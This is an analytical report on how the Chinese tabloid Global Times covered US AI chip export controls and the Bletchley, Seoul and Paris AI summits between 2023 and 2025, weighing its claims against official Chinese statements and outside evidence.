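# How the Global Times covered Western AI governance and US chip controls, 2023–2025

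## What the Global Times is and how it differs from an official voice

The Global Times (环球时报, *Huanqiu Shibao*) is a strongly nationalist Chinese tabloid that mainly covers international affairs. It belongs to the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and publishes separate Chinese and English editions. Between 2023 and 2025 it published articles criticizing several Western AI policies, including the US chip export rules of October 2023 and December 2024, the terms on which Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the American AI company Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese-owned customers.

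Several specialists in Chinese politics think it is a mistake to quote the Global Times as the voice of Beijing, as foreign journalists often do. They disagree about what outsiders can learn from the paper instead.

### Owners, editions and editors

The Global Times began as a weekly in 1993. Its first issue was titled *Global News Digest* (环球文萃), according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), and it took its present name with the second issue. It became a daily in 2006. The Chinese edition now circulates more than two million copies a day, and its nationalism has been part of its appeal from the start.

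The English edition started in April 2009, when the Chinese government was funding a push to compete with foreign media. It is written for foreigners and describes itself as a "key to understanding China's changes", in a passage reprinted in ChinaFile's *Global Times* entry. In its early years it was noticeably milder than the Chinese edition and ran interviews with dissidents, but the two editions later became more alike. China Digital Times' *Who Does Global Times Speak For?* (2016) reports that about twenty foreign editors worked on the English edition that year, on everything except political coverage. One former foreign editor thought the paper existed for its opinion pieces and the rest was filler, which gave reporters some freedom to write about labour protests or gay rights.

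The Global Times ultimately belongs to the Communist Party. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, describes the paper as wholly owned by the People's Daily, whose parent body, People's Daily Press, answers directly to the party's Central Committee. State Media Monitor's *People's Daily* entry adds that People's Daily Press is a party institution that no government body supervises. The usual description, "state tabloid", is therefore a little imprecise. The Global Times does not report to the Foreign Ministry or the Ministry of Commerce, which are part of the government.

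In 2019 the Global Times won a three-year contract to monitor foreign social media for the Foreign Ministry and brief it on the findings. The contract is part of a commercial operation that took in 176 million yuan in 2020 and made a profit of 24.5 million. People's Daily Online, a company listed on the Shanghai exchange, controls the paper's website. China Media Project describes the whole group's priorities as "Party first, profit second". The paper must please the party and sell copies, and indignation about foreigners is an obvious way to do both.

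Hu Xijin, a former army officer, edited the paper from 2005 to December 2021 and made its reputation. Foreign newspapers quoted his editorials for their rudeness; one from the summer of 2016 called Australia a "paper cat" for its stance on the South China Sea. When he left, the party split his two posts, reportedly because Beijing wanted firmer political guidance of the paper. Fan Zhengwei became president and party secretary, and a separate editor-in-chief took over the newsroom. All the AI coverage from 2023 to 2025 was therefore published after Hu left, though he is the source of much of the best testimony about how the paper deals with officials.

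### Whether the paper signals policy

Hu said that the paper reflects official thinking, up to a point. He told Quartz in 2016 that he spent time with officials from the foreign ministry and the security services, that they felt much as his paper did, and that they "can't speak willfully, but I can". An editor has reasons to say this, since it makes his editorials worth reading. But in the same interviews, which China Digital Times excerpted, he also said that officials had rarely ordered an editorial, though he would not say never, and that some of them disliked him. He added that there can be a big gap between the ideas officials share and the policies they adopt, and that some of those ideas never become policy.

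Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst and scholar of Chinese elite politics, takes the opposite view. In a passage quoted by The China Project, she says nothing in the Global Times is "authoritative", because it is a commercial paper and does not represent the People's Daily, even though it is subordinate to that paper. She was advising Michael Swaine, who sorts Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative before drawing conclusions from them in his surveys for the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

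The regulator's behaviour supports Miller. In April 2016 the paper's website polled readers on whether China should take Taiwan by force within three to five years. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, reprimanded the paper, also faulted its coverage of North Korea, Hong Kong and Donald Trump, and gave it a month to correct its procedures. Although Hu dismissed the reprimand as normal, the regulator would have had no need to issue it if the paper printed only what officials wanted.

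Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies nationalist protest in China, takes a position between these two. She told The China Project that early, non-authoritative commentary indicates the domestic pressure the government may be under, though the government is allowing that pressure to exist. Such commentary also marks out the bounds of acceptable debate. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* surveys writings by Chinese scholars who see nationalist opinion as both useful and constraining. It lets negotiators point to an angry public, as Premier Wen Jiabao did in exchange-rate talks with the United States, but it also makes compromise harder. The Global Times's Chinese edition has itself complained, in an editorial, that the public would accept compromise in almost no area of foreign policy.

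In *Popular nationalism*, Zeng and Sparks (2020) examined how the Global Times covered the trade war that Trump began in his first term, and did not find that it mainly channelled popular anger. The newspaper stressed the bad side of the United States, but it also gave considerable space to the harm Trump's policies did to ordinary Americans, did not cast China as the only victim, and presented the US as isolated in a world that wanted free trade. Zeng and Sparks conclude that state-led nationalism remained dominant and made no concessions to popular feeling. Their study covers tariffs under Hu's editorship, so it offers only an expectation for AI coverage, which is that the newspaper may stay quite close to the government in substance and differ from it more in tone.

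### Kinds of article

An article's label shows how far it represents the newspaper's own view. Unsigned articles headed "Global Times editorial" represent it fully, and foreign analysts tend to cite these. The Australia Institute's *Chinese foreign policy brief* (2025), for instance, draws on editorials from the first months of Trump's second term, not all of which are hostile. In the title of one, the newspaper calls on China and the US to look together for the right way for great powers to get along.

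"GT Voice" is an unsigned column in the English edition, so its arguments are also the paper's. It probably ranks just below an editorial. The Global Times' *AI summit a litmus test for UK approach toward China* (2023) bases its argument on reports in the Financial Times, the Guardian and Politico, and cites no Chinese official's view of the summit. The paper published this position on 19 October 2023, before Beijing had confirmed that it would attend.

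An "Observer" commentary runs in the opinion pages and can mix several voices. The Global Times' *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024) came out the day after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for talks on AI. It opens with the Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting, taken from a ministry department's WeChat channel. Some paragraphs later it attributes American talk of a China threat to a "pathological mind-set", a phrase that is the paper's own and does not come from the ministry's account. An academic from Fudan University then gives a judgement about American military uses of AI, and the piece ends in the first person plural. Readers therefore have to work out whose view each sentence gives. The Global Times' "Observer" commentaries have no official rank, but the label can mislead because the People's Daily has at times run "observer" articles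 that had a semi-official one.

In its news reports, the Global Times rarely needs to give its own opinion, because it can quote an expert. The reporter states an event, an academic or industry analyst explains what it means, and the headline adopts the expert's judgement. *Intensifying US limits on AI chip exports to China* (2023), published on 18 October, follows this pattern. It opens by attributing to "Chinese observers" the view that new American limits will backfire on American firms. The observers are Xiang Ligang, who heads the Information Consumption Alliance, and Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, both of whom work in Beijing and spoke to the paper that day. The headline puts "will hurt American companies" in quotation marks, although the article quotes nobody using those words.

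This format includes some real journalism. The same report gives share prices and a statement from the Dutch machine maker ASML, and Ma concedes that Chinese AI firms will feel less secure and may rush to buy chips. But it quotes no analyst who disagrees, and readers can't tell how many people the reporter called or whether the question was leading. The opinion is formally Xiang's and Ma's, so the paper can drop it later without reversing a position of its own. It seems fair to treat such a judgement as one the paper was willing to spread, which is a weaker claim than calling it the paper's view and much weaker than calling it China's.

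### What counts as an official position

China's official position is what a Chinese leader, ministry or government spokesperson says in their own name. These sources differ in weight. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, rank them by the standing of whoever issues the words, with the highest authority in the top row:

| Leaders | Government statements | People's Daily commentary |
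|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Statement by the government | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice premier | Statement by the Foreign Ministry | Commentator article |
| Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Statement by the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson | "Observer" article |
| Provincial party chief or governor | Remark at a Foreign Ministry press briefing | Other quasi-authoritative commentary |

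A speech by Xi Jinping thus outranks a ministry's statement, which outranks a spokesperson's reply to a reporter. The table has no row for the Global Times. Godwin and Miller drew up the ranking to read military warnings, and it works best for that purpose. In the border crisis with Vietnam, the level of the speaker rose as the matter grew more serious. Regional officials made the first protests in July 1978, the Foreign Ministry was issuing "strong protests" in its own name by late October, and a government statement accompanied the attack of 17 February 1979. Chip controls are a different kind of dispute, and the table leaves out the Ministry of Commerce, which handles much of it. But the principle carries over fairly easily, and Miller argued again in 2018 that the premises behind this way of reading Chinese media still hold, despite changes in the media.

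Statements from all the levels appeared in mid-October 2023. On the 13th, four days before Washington announced its new chip rules, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin answered a question about them at a briefing, saying that China opposes the US "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing" trade and technology. On the 18th, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for governing AI. The same day, the Ministry of Commerce called on Washington to remove its chip restrictions and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. The Global Times report of the 18th ends with Wang's answer from the 13th.

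Wang's phrase is a stock formula that does not depend on what the rules contain, so it could be ready before they were. Fifteen months later, as Trump's second term began, The Australia Institute noted that China's "formulaic statements" about American weaponisation of trade had continued. Godwin and Miller write that at the lowest levels of the ranking, Beijing may simply be putting its position on record. One more repetition is therefore weak evidence of Chinese intentions. A new phrase, or the old one from a more senior speaker, would be stronger evidence, and so is the commerce ministry's promise of measures, though vague.

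When the Global Times and a ministry both comment on an event, their claims, tone and omissions are worth comparing. In the report of 18 October, the claims differ. Wang objects on principle, citing fair competition and supply chains, and expects harm to "the whole world". Only the two analysts say that the rules will hurt American chipmakers in particular and speed up the progress of Chinese ones. Close reading of a set of articles can show what the paper printed on a given day beside what officials said, but not how often it printed such things.

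Omissions need the most caution. Spokespeople give short answers that cover few points, so a ministry's silence on a point is weak evidence that it disagrees. Censorship can also explain what the Global Times leaves out. According to a leaked directive that is hard to authenticate, censors told Chinese outlets a week before Trump's first inauguration to use only copy from Xinhua, the state news agency, on relations with the United States, and to print no unauthorised criticism of Trump.

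## The claim that US chip controls backfire

The Global Times argued that US chip controls hurt American companies by reducing their sales and push China to make its own advanced chips sooner. It made this case when the US tightened its rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and again in 2025 and 2026. Its full argument also includes the claims that the controls have little effect on China and that other countries resent the pressure on them. The claims about lost sales and about demand for Chinese chips are fairly strong. The claim that the controls have little effect on China is weak, and China's premier has contradicted it.

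### The rules of 2023 and 2024

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, responded by designing the A800 and H800 to stay just under the limits. New rules issued on 17 October 2023 restricted both. According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the Commerce Department now judged a chip by its total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly performance per unit of chip area. The department also restricted more chipmaking machines and extended licence requirements to over 40 other countries to make it harder for dealers there to pass chips on to China. It put 13 Chinese firms, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List, which bars them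 from buying controlled American goods without a licence.

The rules of 2 December 2024 focused more on China's ability to make such chips itself. The department listed another 140 entities, nearly all Chinese, and barred sales to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's, was buying it abroad, notably from Samsung. The department also set new limits on chipmaking tools to hinder a technique that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's chips, uses to make finer circuits with older machines. Washington also claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even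 one chip made with American equipment, though it exempted 33 countries from some of these restrictions.

### Lost American sales

In the Global Times report of 18 October 2023, the industry figure Xiang Ligang said that the damage to US chipmakers was already showing in their share prices. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 5 percent after the news. A one-day fall reflects investors' fears, which may differ from the company's later losses. The report added that the Chinese mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan had supplied 47 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2023. That figure overstates Nvidia's exposure, because the controls did not close the Taiwanese market. *Backlash From Key Chinese Industries as U.S. Expands Chip Export Restrictions* (2024), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global, gives a much lower figure for China in Nvidia's next fiscal year, 17 percent.

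American companies made the same complaint. After the 2022 rules, the chip-equipment maker Lam Research warned that it could lose up to $2.5 billion in revenue. According to CSIS, the US Semiconductor Industry Association objected in October 2023 that broad controls imposed by one country "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". Two years later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had dropped from roughly 95 percent to zero. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* repeats the figure.

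The Global Times was right that US firms would lose sales, but by 2026 both Washington and Beijing were causing the losses. The Trump administration approved sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, to ten Chinese companies, and Beijing objected. By mid-May, according to the American think tank Brookings, Nvidia had not sold them any.

### Whether China feels the controls

Xiang expected a "limited" effect on China's AI industry. Ma Jihua, the other analyst in the 2023 report, conceded some short-term insecurity but thought Chinese firms would later avoid American suppliers. The Global Times editorial of 4 December 2024, *Why are American chips ‘no longer safe and reliable’?*, went further and put the actual effect of the new rules at "close to zero". It cited Huawei, which had lost its American suppliers years earlier and still moved up to more advanced products.

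The same editorial predicted that the rules would "severely disrupt" global supply chains. This contradicts its claim of zero effect unless "effect" means slowing China down, as Washington wanted, and the disruption falls on everyone who trades in chips. The text supports this reading, since it cites Huawei as evidence of zero effect and mentions the disruption in a passage about Japan, South Korea and other countries.

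But the reconciliation is only partial, because many of the supply chains in question lead to China. When a Korean toolmaker stops shipping to a Chinese factory, the toolmaker loses a customer and the factory loses a machine. The controls could heavily disrupt these supply chains without hurting China only if Chinese firms could quickly replace what they used to import. Ma's version, in which China suffers at first and later becomes self-reliant, is therefore easier to defend than the editorial's.

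The editorial's headline suggests the same thing. On 3 December four Chinese associations, for the internet, car, semiconductor and telecommunications industries, had declared American chips "no longer safe and reliable" and urged Chinese companies to be cautious about buying them. The paper defended the advice by arguing that Washington had neglected the stability of supply. That is a reasonable worry for a carmaker that could lose its supplier overnight, but only because losing American chips would do harm. Caixin Global described the supporting technology around AI chips from Huawei and another Chinese firm, Iluvatar CoreX, as still at an early stage.

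Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the controls do limit China's AI industry. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, describes Chinese production of AI chips as severely constrained. It also reports that Premier Li Qiang and Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, have both publicly named the US controls as China's biggest constraint in AI. CFR had a reason to stress the shortage, because it was warning about the consequences of selling China the H200 chip, but Li and Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy.

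Companies' behaviour fits what Li and Liang said. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* names Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese firms that hoped to buy the H200 even as commentators at home warned against dependence. According to a Financial Times report cited in *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, which delayed the model.

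Chinese AI models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best publicly available closed model in reaching the same score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better model appears. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

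These figures count against the expectation that the controls would give the US a growing lead, at least in models the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But the figures don't show that the controls had no effect. Nobody knows how close Chinese labs would be with all the chips they wanted, and a lab can match a rival's score while lacking the computers to serve as many customers. Some of the progress also depended on American hardware. The research firm Rhodium Group points out that DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy.

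Evasion also complicates the editorial's claim. The Global Times relayed criticism that the 2024 rules were "riddled with loopholes", and the earlier rules did have some. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had set up shell companies to keep obtaining American equipment. Where that works, the controls fail, but they fail because Chinese firms still want American tools badly enough to deceive the sellers, which counts against claims of Chinese self-reliance.

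### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chips

As evidence of faster progress, Xiang told the Global Times that Chinese chipmakers supplied about 5 percent of the country's semiconductors by volume in 2018 and 17 percent in 2022, and that their share might reach 25 percent by the end of 2023.

These numbers are weak evidence about AI chips. A count by volume treats a cheap washing machine chip the same as a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars, so China could double its share without making one competitive AI chip. The timing also weakens the claim that the controls backfired, because nearly all the growth from 5 to 17 percent came before the first AI chip controls in October 2022, although Washington had already stopped Taiwan's TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. Xiang himself attributed the growth to China's drive to replace imports.

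Sales of Chinese AI chips are better evidence. Revenue at the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 4,348 percent in the first half of 2025, to 2.88 billion yuan ($407 million), Caixin Global (2025) reports. The percentage is so large partly because revenue was only about 65 million yuan in the same months of 2024. Still, many of Cambricon's customers would probably have bought from Nvidia if they had been free to. Chinese firms continued to prefer Nvidia's H200 for training AI models, according to Caixin Global (2026).

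Some prominent Americans accept this part of the argument. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated its export controls. Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips ‘anywhere’ breaks its export controls* (2025) reports the guidance and quotes the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who told CNN that the bans had forced the Chinese to go "full speed ahead" in chip manufacturing. Two months later American officials were defending the sale of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, partly because they did not want China to replace imports completely, according to a question put to China's Ministry of Commerce and translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*.

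However, some of the controls help Chinese chipmakers and others hinder them. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei and Cambricon customers they would otherwise have to win. A ban on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips they can produce. After the 2022 rules, SMIC's co-chief executive said that operations had stalled for lack of "bottleneck equipment", and Yangtze Memory began laying off a tenth of its staff. The backfire argument describes the first effect well but mostly leaves out the second, even though the December 2024 rules were chiefly about tools and memory. Demand for Chinese AI chips has clearly jumped, but it is much harder to say whether China now makes more good chips than it would have made with free access to foreign chipmaking tools.

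### Whether other countries resent them

In the December 2024 editorial, the Global Times named seven places that the rules would affect: Japan, the Netherlands, Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. It complained that the US had fallen ill and was making everyone else "take the medicine". The complaint has a basis, since the US had claimed control over machines that foreign companies build in foreign factories. But the Global Times described the rule too broadly. It wrote that a single chip made with American technology would bring "a product" under US control, when the rule covers chipmaking equipment and its widest version applies to only some of the listed Chinese companies.

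Of the seven on the list, only Japan and the Netherlands are exempt. They run their own export controls, so the US rule does not cover what their toolmakers sell from home. CSIS suggests that the two countries had some reason to be grateful, because the rule gives firms such as the Dutch company ASML less incentive to move production abroad. Investors in Tokyo were not alarmed. Kurtenbach (2024), in *U.S. adds 140 firms to list of Chinese technology companies*, reported for the Associated Press that Tokyo Electron's shares rose 4.6 percent on 3 December, when the Japanese market as a whole gained 2.3 percent. Shares in Naura, whose companies were on the new list, fell 3 percent.

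The Global Times offered little evidence of resentment. The editorial appealed to "mainstream international opinion" but named no foreign government that had objected and no foreign outlet except the New York Times. The 2023 report included ASML's statement that it expected no material effect on its finances, which weakened the paper's case. A grievance would be most likely in South Korea, because its toolmakers lost sales from their home factories as well. Yet CSIS thinks Seoul might rather be subject to the American rule than adopt similar controls itself and risk Chinese retaliation.

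### What Chinese officials said and did

China's Ministry of Commerce made part of the same argument. On 18 October 2023, it called the new controls "improper", asked Washington to lift them, and said that American chip companies "have suffered huge losses" and that firms in other countries had suffered too, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023). The quoted remarks don't include the claim that China would hardly notice the controls. A ministry asking another government to remove a measure has little to gain by calling it harmless, but a newspaper can do so to reassure its readers.

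In December 2024 Chinese officials and the Global Times again agreed that the controls were disruptive, and the officials' language was at least as harsh as the editorial's. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian protested that the US was "maliciously suppressing China's technology progress" and destabilising supply chains, and the commerce ministry spoke of "economic coercion".

On 3 December the commerce ministry also stopped exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have civilian and military uses, and tightened its checks on graphite. It had already restricted gallium and germanium in July 2023. Under the notice, quoted in WorldECR's *China hits back as US adds 140 companies to Entity List* (2024), anyone "from any country or region" who passed the banned goods on to the US would be legally accountable. China thus claimed authority over foreign traders on the same day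 that the Global Times was preparing to condemn America's "long-arm jurisdiction".

The editorial, published just after midnight, does not mention the ban, though it discusses the industry associations' statements, which came out the same day as the ban. A deadline may explain the omission, but the ban would also have fitted badly into an article that blamed the US alone for unstable supply chains and promised that China would keep deepening its cooperation with foreign companies.

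The Global Times was also not obviously harsher than China Daily, the state's main English-language broadsheet. China Daily's editorial on the 2023 rules, *Washington gives in to its dark side* (2023), called the American case on security and human rights "fabricated". The Global Times report published the day before was calmer, though news reports usually are. The papers differed more in how confident they were about China. China Daily conceded that the American policy would "hurt both countries", while the 2024 Global Times editorial made no such concession. That difference had narrowed by May 2025, when Ma Si's *Experts* (2025) in China Daily cited specialists who thought the restrictions on Huawei were "doomed to fail" and had helped China's chip industry.

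### From unreliable chips to unsafe ones

When the four associations called American chips unsafe, the Global Times explained the danger as a risk that Washington might cut off the supply. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities and state media warned instead of a danger in the chips themselves. The dispute was over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and allowed it again in July. The Foreign Ministry's first response was low-key. According to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, the ministry simply repeated its usual objection to politicising trade.

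On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 (Fortune, 2025). The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. The People's Daily, which owns the Global Times, then ran an opinion piece headed "How can we trust you, Nvidia?" (Tech Edition, 2025). A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called the chip "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

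Security was probably not China's only motive for discouraging use of the H20. The China Daily comment *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) presented the chip as an American attempt to stop Huawei's Ascend. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August the authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, especially for government work. Either concern about back doors or a wish to find customers for Huawei could have led to this advice, so the advice alone doesn't show which mattered more.

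When Washington approved H200 chip sales to China in January 2026, the Global Times published a commentary before Beijing had responded officially. The Shanghai government's information office (SHIO) reprinted it as *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China’s technological self-reliance* (2026). The commentary described the approval both as an "implicit acknowledgment" that blocking China had failed and as a scheme to slow China down by selling it second-best technology. ThePrint reported that Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, also attributed the decision to pressure rather than goodwill.

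Those two readings are compatible, because if bans spur Chinese chipmakers, US chip sales should slow them. But the commentary ends with the claim that outsiders "cannot alter the historical course" of China's self-reliance, whether they restrict chips or allow them. If that were true, the controls could not have sped up self-reliance. Beijing acted as though the choice mattered. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* reports that it limited H200 imports while pushing for self-sufficiency.

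## The charge that Western summits and safety institutes exclude China

The Global Times also accused Western governments of making rules for AI without China. It argued that rules written by a "small circle" of American allies have no legitimacy for other countries, and would not work anyway because China has too much of the world's AI industry. The argument that they would not work is fairly strong for dangers that cross borders, and the British government partly accepted it. The argument about legitimacy applies better to the many countries that Britain did not invite to its 2023 summit than to China, which attended that summit and the next two.

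None of these articles rejects AI safety as a goal. The paper's complaint was about who writes the rules. An editorial in the Chinese edition, Global Times' *“同球共济”为AI治理提供中国方案* (2025), counts developing "good AI" that will not seize power from people among the problems that all of humanity shares, and says that the whole world should write the rules.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China over objections from his own party. The Guardian reported in September that Chinese officials might be allowed to attend only the first day.

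In its GT Voice column of 19 October, the Global Times called the summit a "litmus test" of whether Britain was becoming "rational and pragmatic" about China. It argued that the West could not set up a system of AI regulation without China, because China had such a large market, so many researchers and so much computing power. About half the column is about trade between Britain and China rather than AI.

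The column claimed too much. The European Union does not need Beijing's agreement to regulate the AI systems that companies sell in Europe. But no government alone can stop a company in another country from releasing a dangerous model that anyone can download. China's cooperation matters a great deal for that risk and much less for ordinary consumer protection.

The 31 October news report, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), was gloomier. Under the subheading "Doomed expectations", Shen Yi of Fudan University said that Britain was too far behind in AI to lead on governing it. Qin An, a security specialist at the China Society of Police Law, said that "like-minded" countries were following the US in forming a "small circle" of core allies. He also said that these allies were in "white-hot competition" to lead on AI, and cited the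 executive order President Biden had signed two days before the summit. Qin's two claims could both be true, but competition among the allies would make them less like a bloc with one set of rules.

To show China's importance in AI, the report cited a brokerage's count of at least 130 Chinese large language models, or 40 percent of the world's total, compared with 50 percent for the United States. The number of models is weak evidence of their quality.

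The Global Times editorial of 1 November, *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023), was friendlier. It said that AI needed a common "steering wheel and brakes" and that the summit was useful whatever Britain's motives. It mentioned Biden's order and the EU's AI Act without criticism. It also complained that foreign media were treating China's attendance as a sign of better relations with Britain, a reading it called "somewhat narrow and limited". The GT Voice column had read the summit in much the same way thirteen days earlier.

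China, the US, Britain and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from AI. On 2 November, Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) welcomed it. Li Zonghui, a legal academic in Nanjing, predicted that people would one day see the declaration as the origin of AI governance. But the report also called Western countries "hypocritical" for courting China on some matters while cracking down on it in others. By then it had firm evidence of exclusion, because Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". The report also repeated Qin's remark about a "small circle" in nearly the same words as two days before.

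The Global Times praised some parts of the summit and was suspicious of others, consistently judging each by whether China was included. But this standard made its argument hard to refute, because it treated an invitation as proof that China was indispensable and a closed session as proof that the West was hostile.

### Britain's reasons

Sunak's case for inviting China was close to the Global Times's own. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) covers both this argument and the reasons for caution. The government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" in its foreign policy review. Britain had kept Huawei out of its 5G network and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange,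 an email system. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation and work with allies instead.

The Global Times called the worry about spying "unfounded" and did not discuss the hacking. The worry is reasonable for some meetings. A session on how well AI models can break into computer networks could help China, which Britain accuses of such break-ins. But the worry is a poor reason to exclude China from a general declaration, and Britain did not do so.

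### What Chinese officials asked for

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out the day after Washington tightened its chip rules. In the text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China asks governments to:

- keep AI under human control, and test and manage systems according to their risk;
- respect other countries' laws when supplying AI to them, and not use it to manipulate public opinion or interfere in their politics;
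- be prudent about military uses, especially if they are major powers;
- give every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system, and share the technology as open source;
- give developing countries more say, and discuss an international AI institution within the United Nations.

The initiative also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. It objects as well to disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Global Times editorial of 1 November repeats both points almost word for word and treats them as important to agreement between China, the US and the EU. Chatham House took the words about barriers and coercion as an indirect reference to American policy.

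The initiative's clause against groups that obstruct a country's AI development applies more directly to chip controls than to summits. Export controls obstruct that development on purpose, whereas the closed session at Bletchley Park did not stop any Chinese company from developing AI. The initiative's calls for wide participation and broad consensus fit the Global Times's complaint about the summit more closely.

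At Bletchley, the vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke more politely than the paper's experts. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation called the summit an important platform, promoted Xi's initiative and asked for more representation of developing countries. Wu wanted an international mechanism "with universal participation". Xinhua's account includes no complaint about closed sessions. This doesn't show that Beijing was content, since guests at a conference tend to be polite. But only Wu's polite remarks were official in the Global Times report of 2 November, which also carried Qin's comment about a "small circle".

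The harshest attack on the summit came from another state newspaper, China Daily, in its editorial of 17 September 2023, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation*. The editorial called Britain's lack of autonomy on China "pathetically self-evident" and said that unless China took part fully, the summit would let a "US-led club" impose its own rules. It blamed Washington's objections for Britain's hesitation, but the Global Times later pointed out that Biden's top science adviser had called the invitation a "terrific idea". Timing probably explains some of the difference in tone, since China Daily was writing while the terms of the invitation were in doubt and the Global Times editorial appeared after China had accepted.

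### Seoul and Paris

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* notes that China sent representatives but did not sign. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did sign a separate set of voluntary safety commitments. Searches in English and Chinese found no Global Times article on the Seoul summit.

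France called its summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and was more interested in investment than in risk. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model. *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025), the Global Times' preview of the summit, presented DeepSeek as the reason to listen to China. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said DeepSeek had broken the monopoly of a few large companies. This was a better argument than the count of 130 models, because foreign companies were already adopting DeepSeek's work. Zhang Linghan, another Chinese academic, said open models give poorer countries access to good AI, but conceded that they also make cooperation against misuse more urgent.

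The Global Times published its editorial on the summit in both English and Chinese. The English version, *Hope Paris summit opens a new chapter in global AI cooperation* (2025), calls for clear rules like "traffic lights" and accuses a few countries of forcing others to "pick sides". The Chinese version, *希望巴黎峰会开启全球AI合作新章* (2025), makes the same argument in slightly harsher language. It describes American lawmakers' wish to "counter" China's AI, as the English puts it, with 围剿, a military term for encircling and destroying an enemy.

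Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the Paris declaration, but the US and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned governments against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI. He said partnering with them "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to Ratopati's *China says opposes 'politicising' technology after Vance's AI warning*.

A reporter from the French news agency AFP asked China's Foreign Ministry about the speech and the American refusal. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), Guo answered that China opposes "drawing lines along ideological difference" and politicising technology. The quoted phrase recalls the 2023 initiative. Guo did not comment directly on the refusal, though he had just said that China's signature showed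 its "positive attitude".

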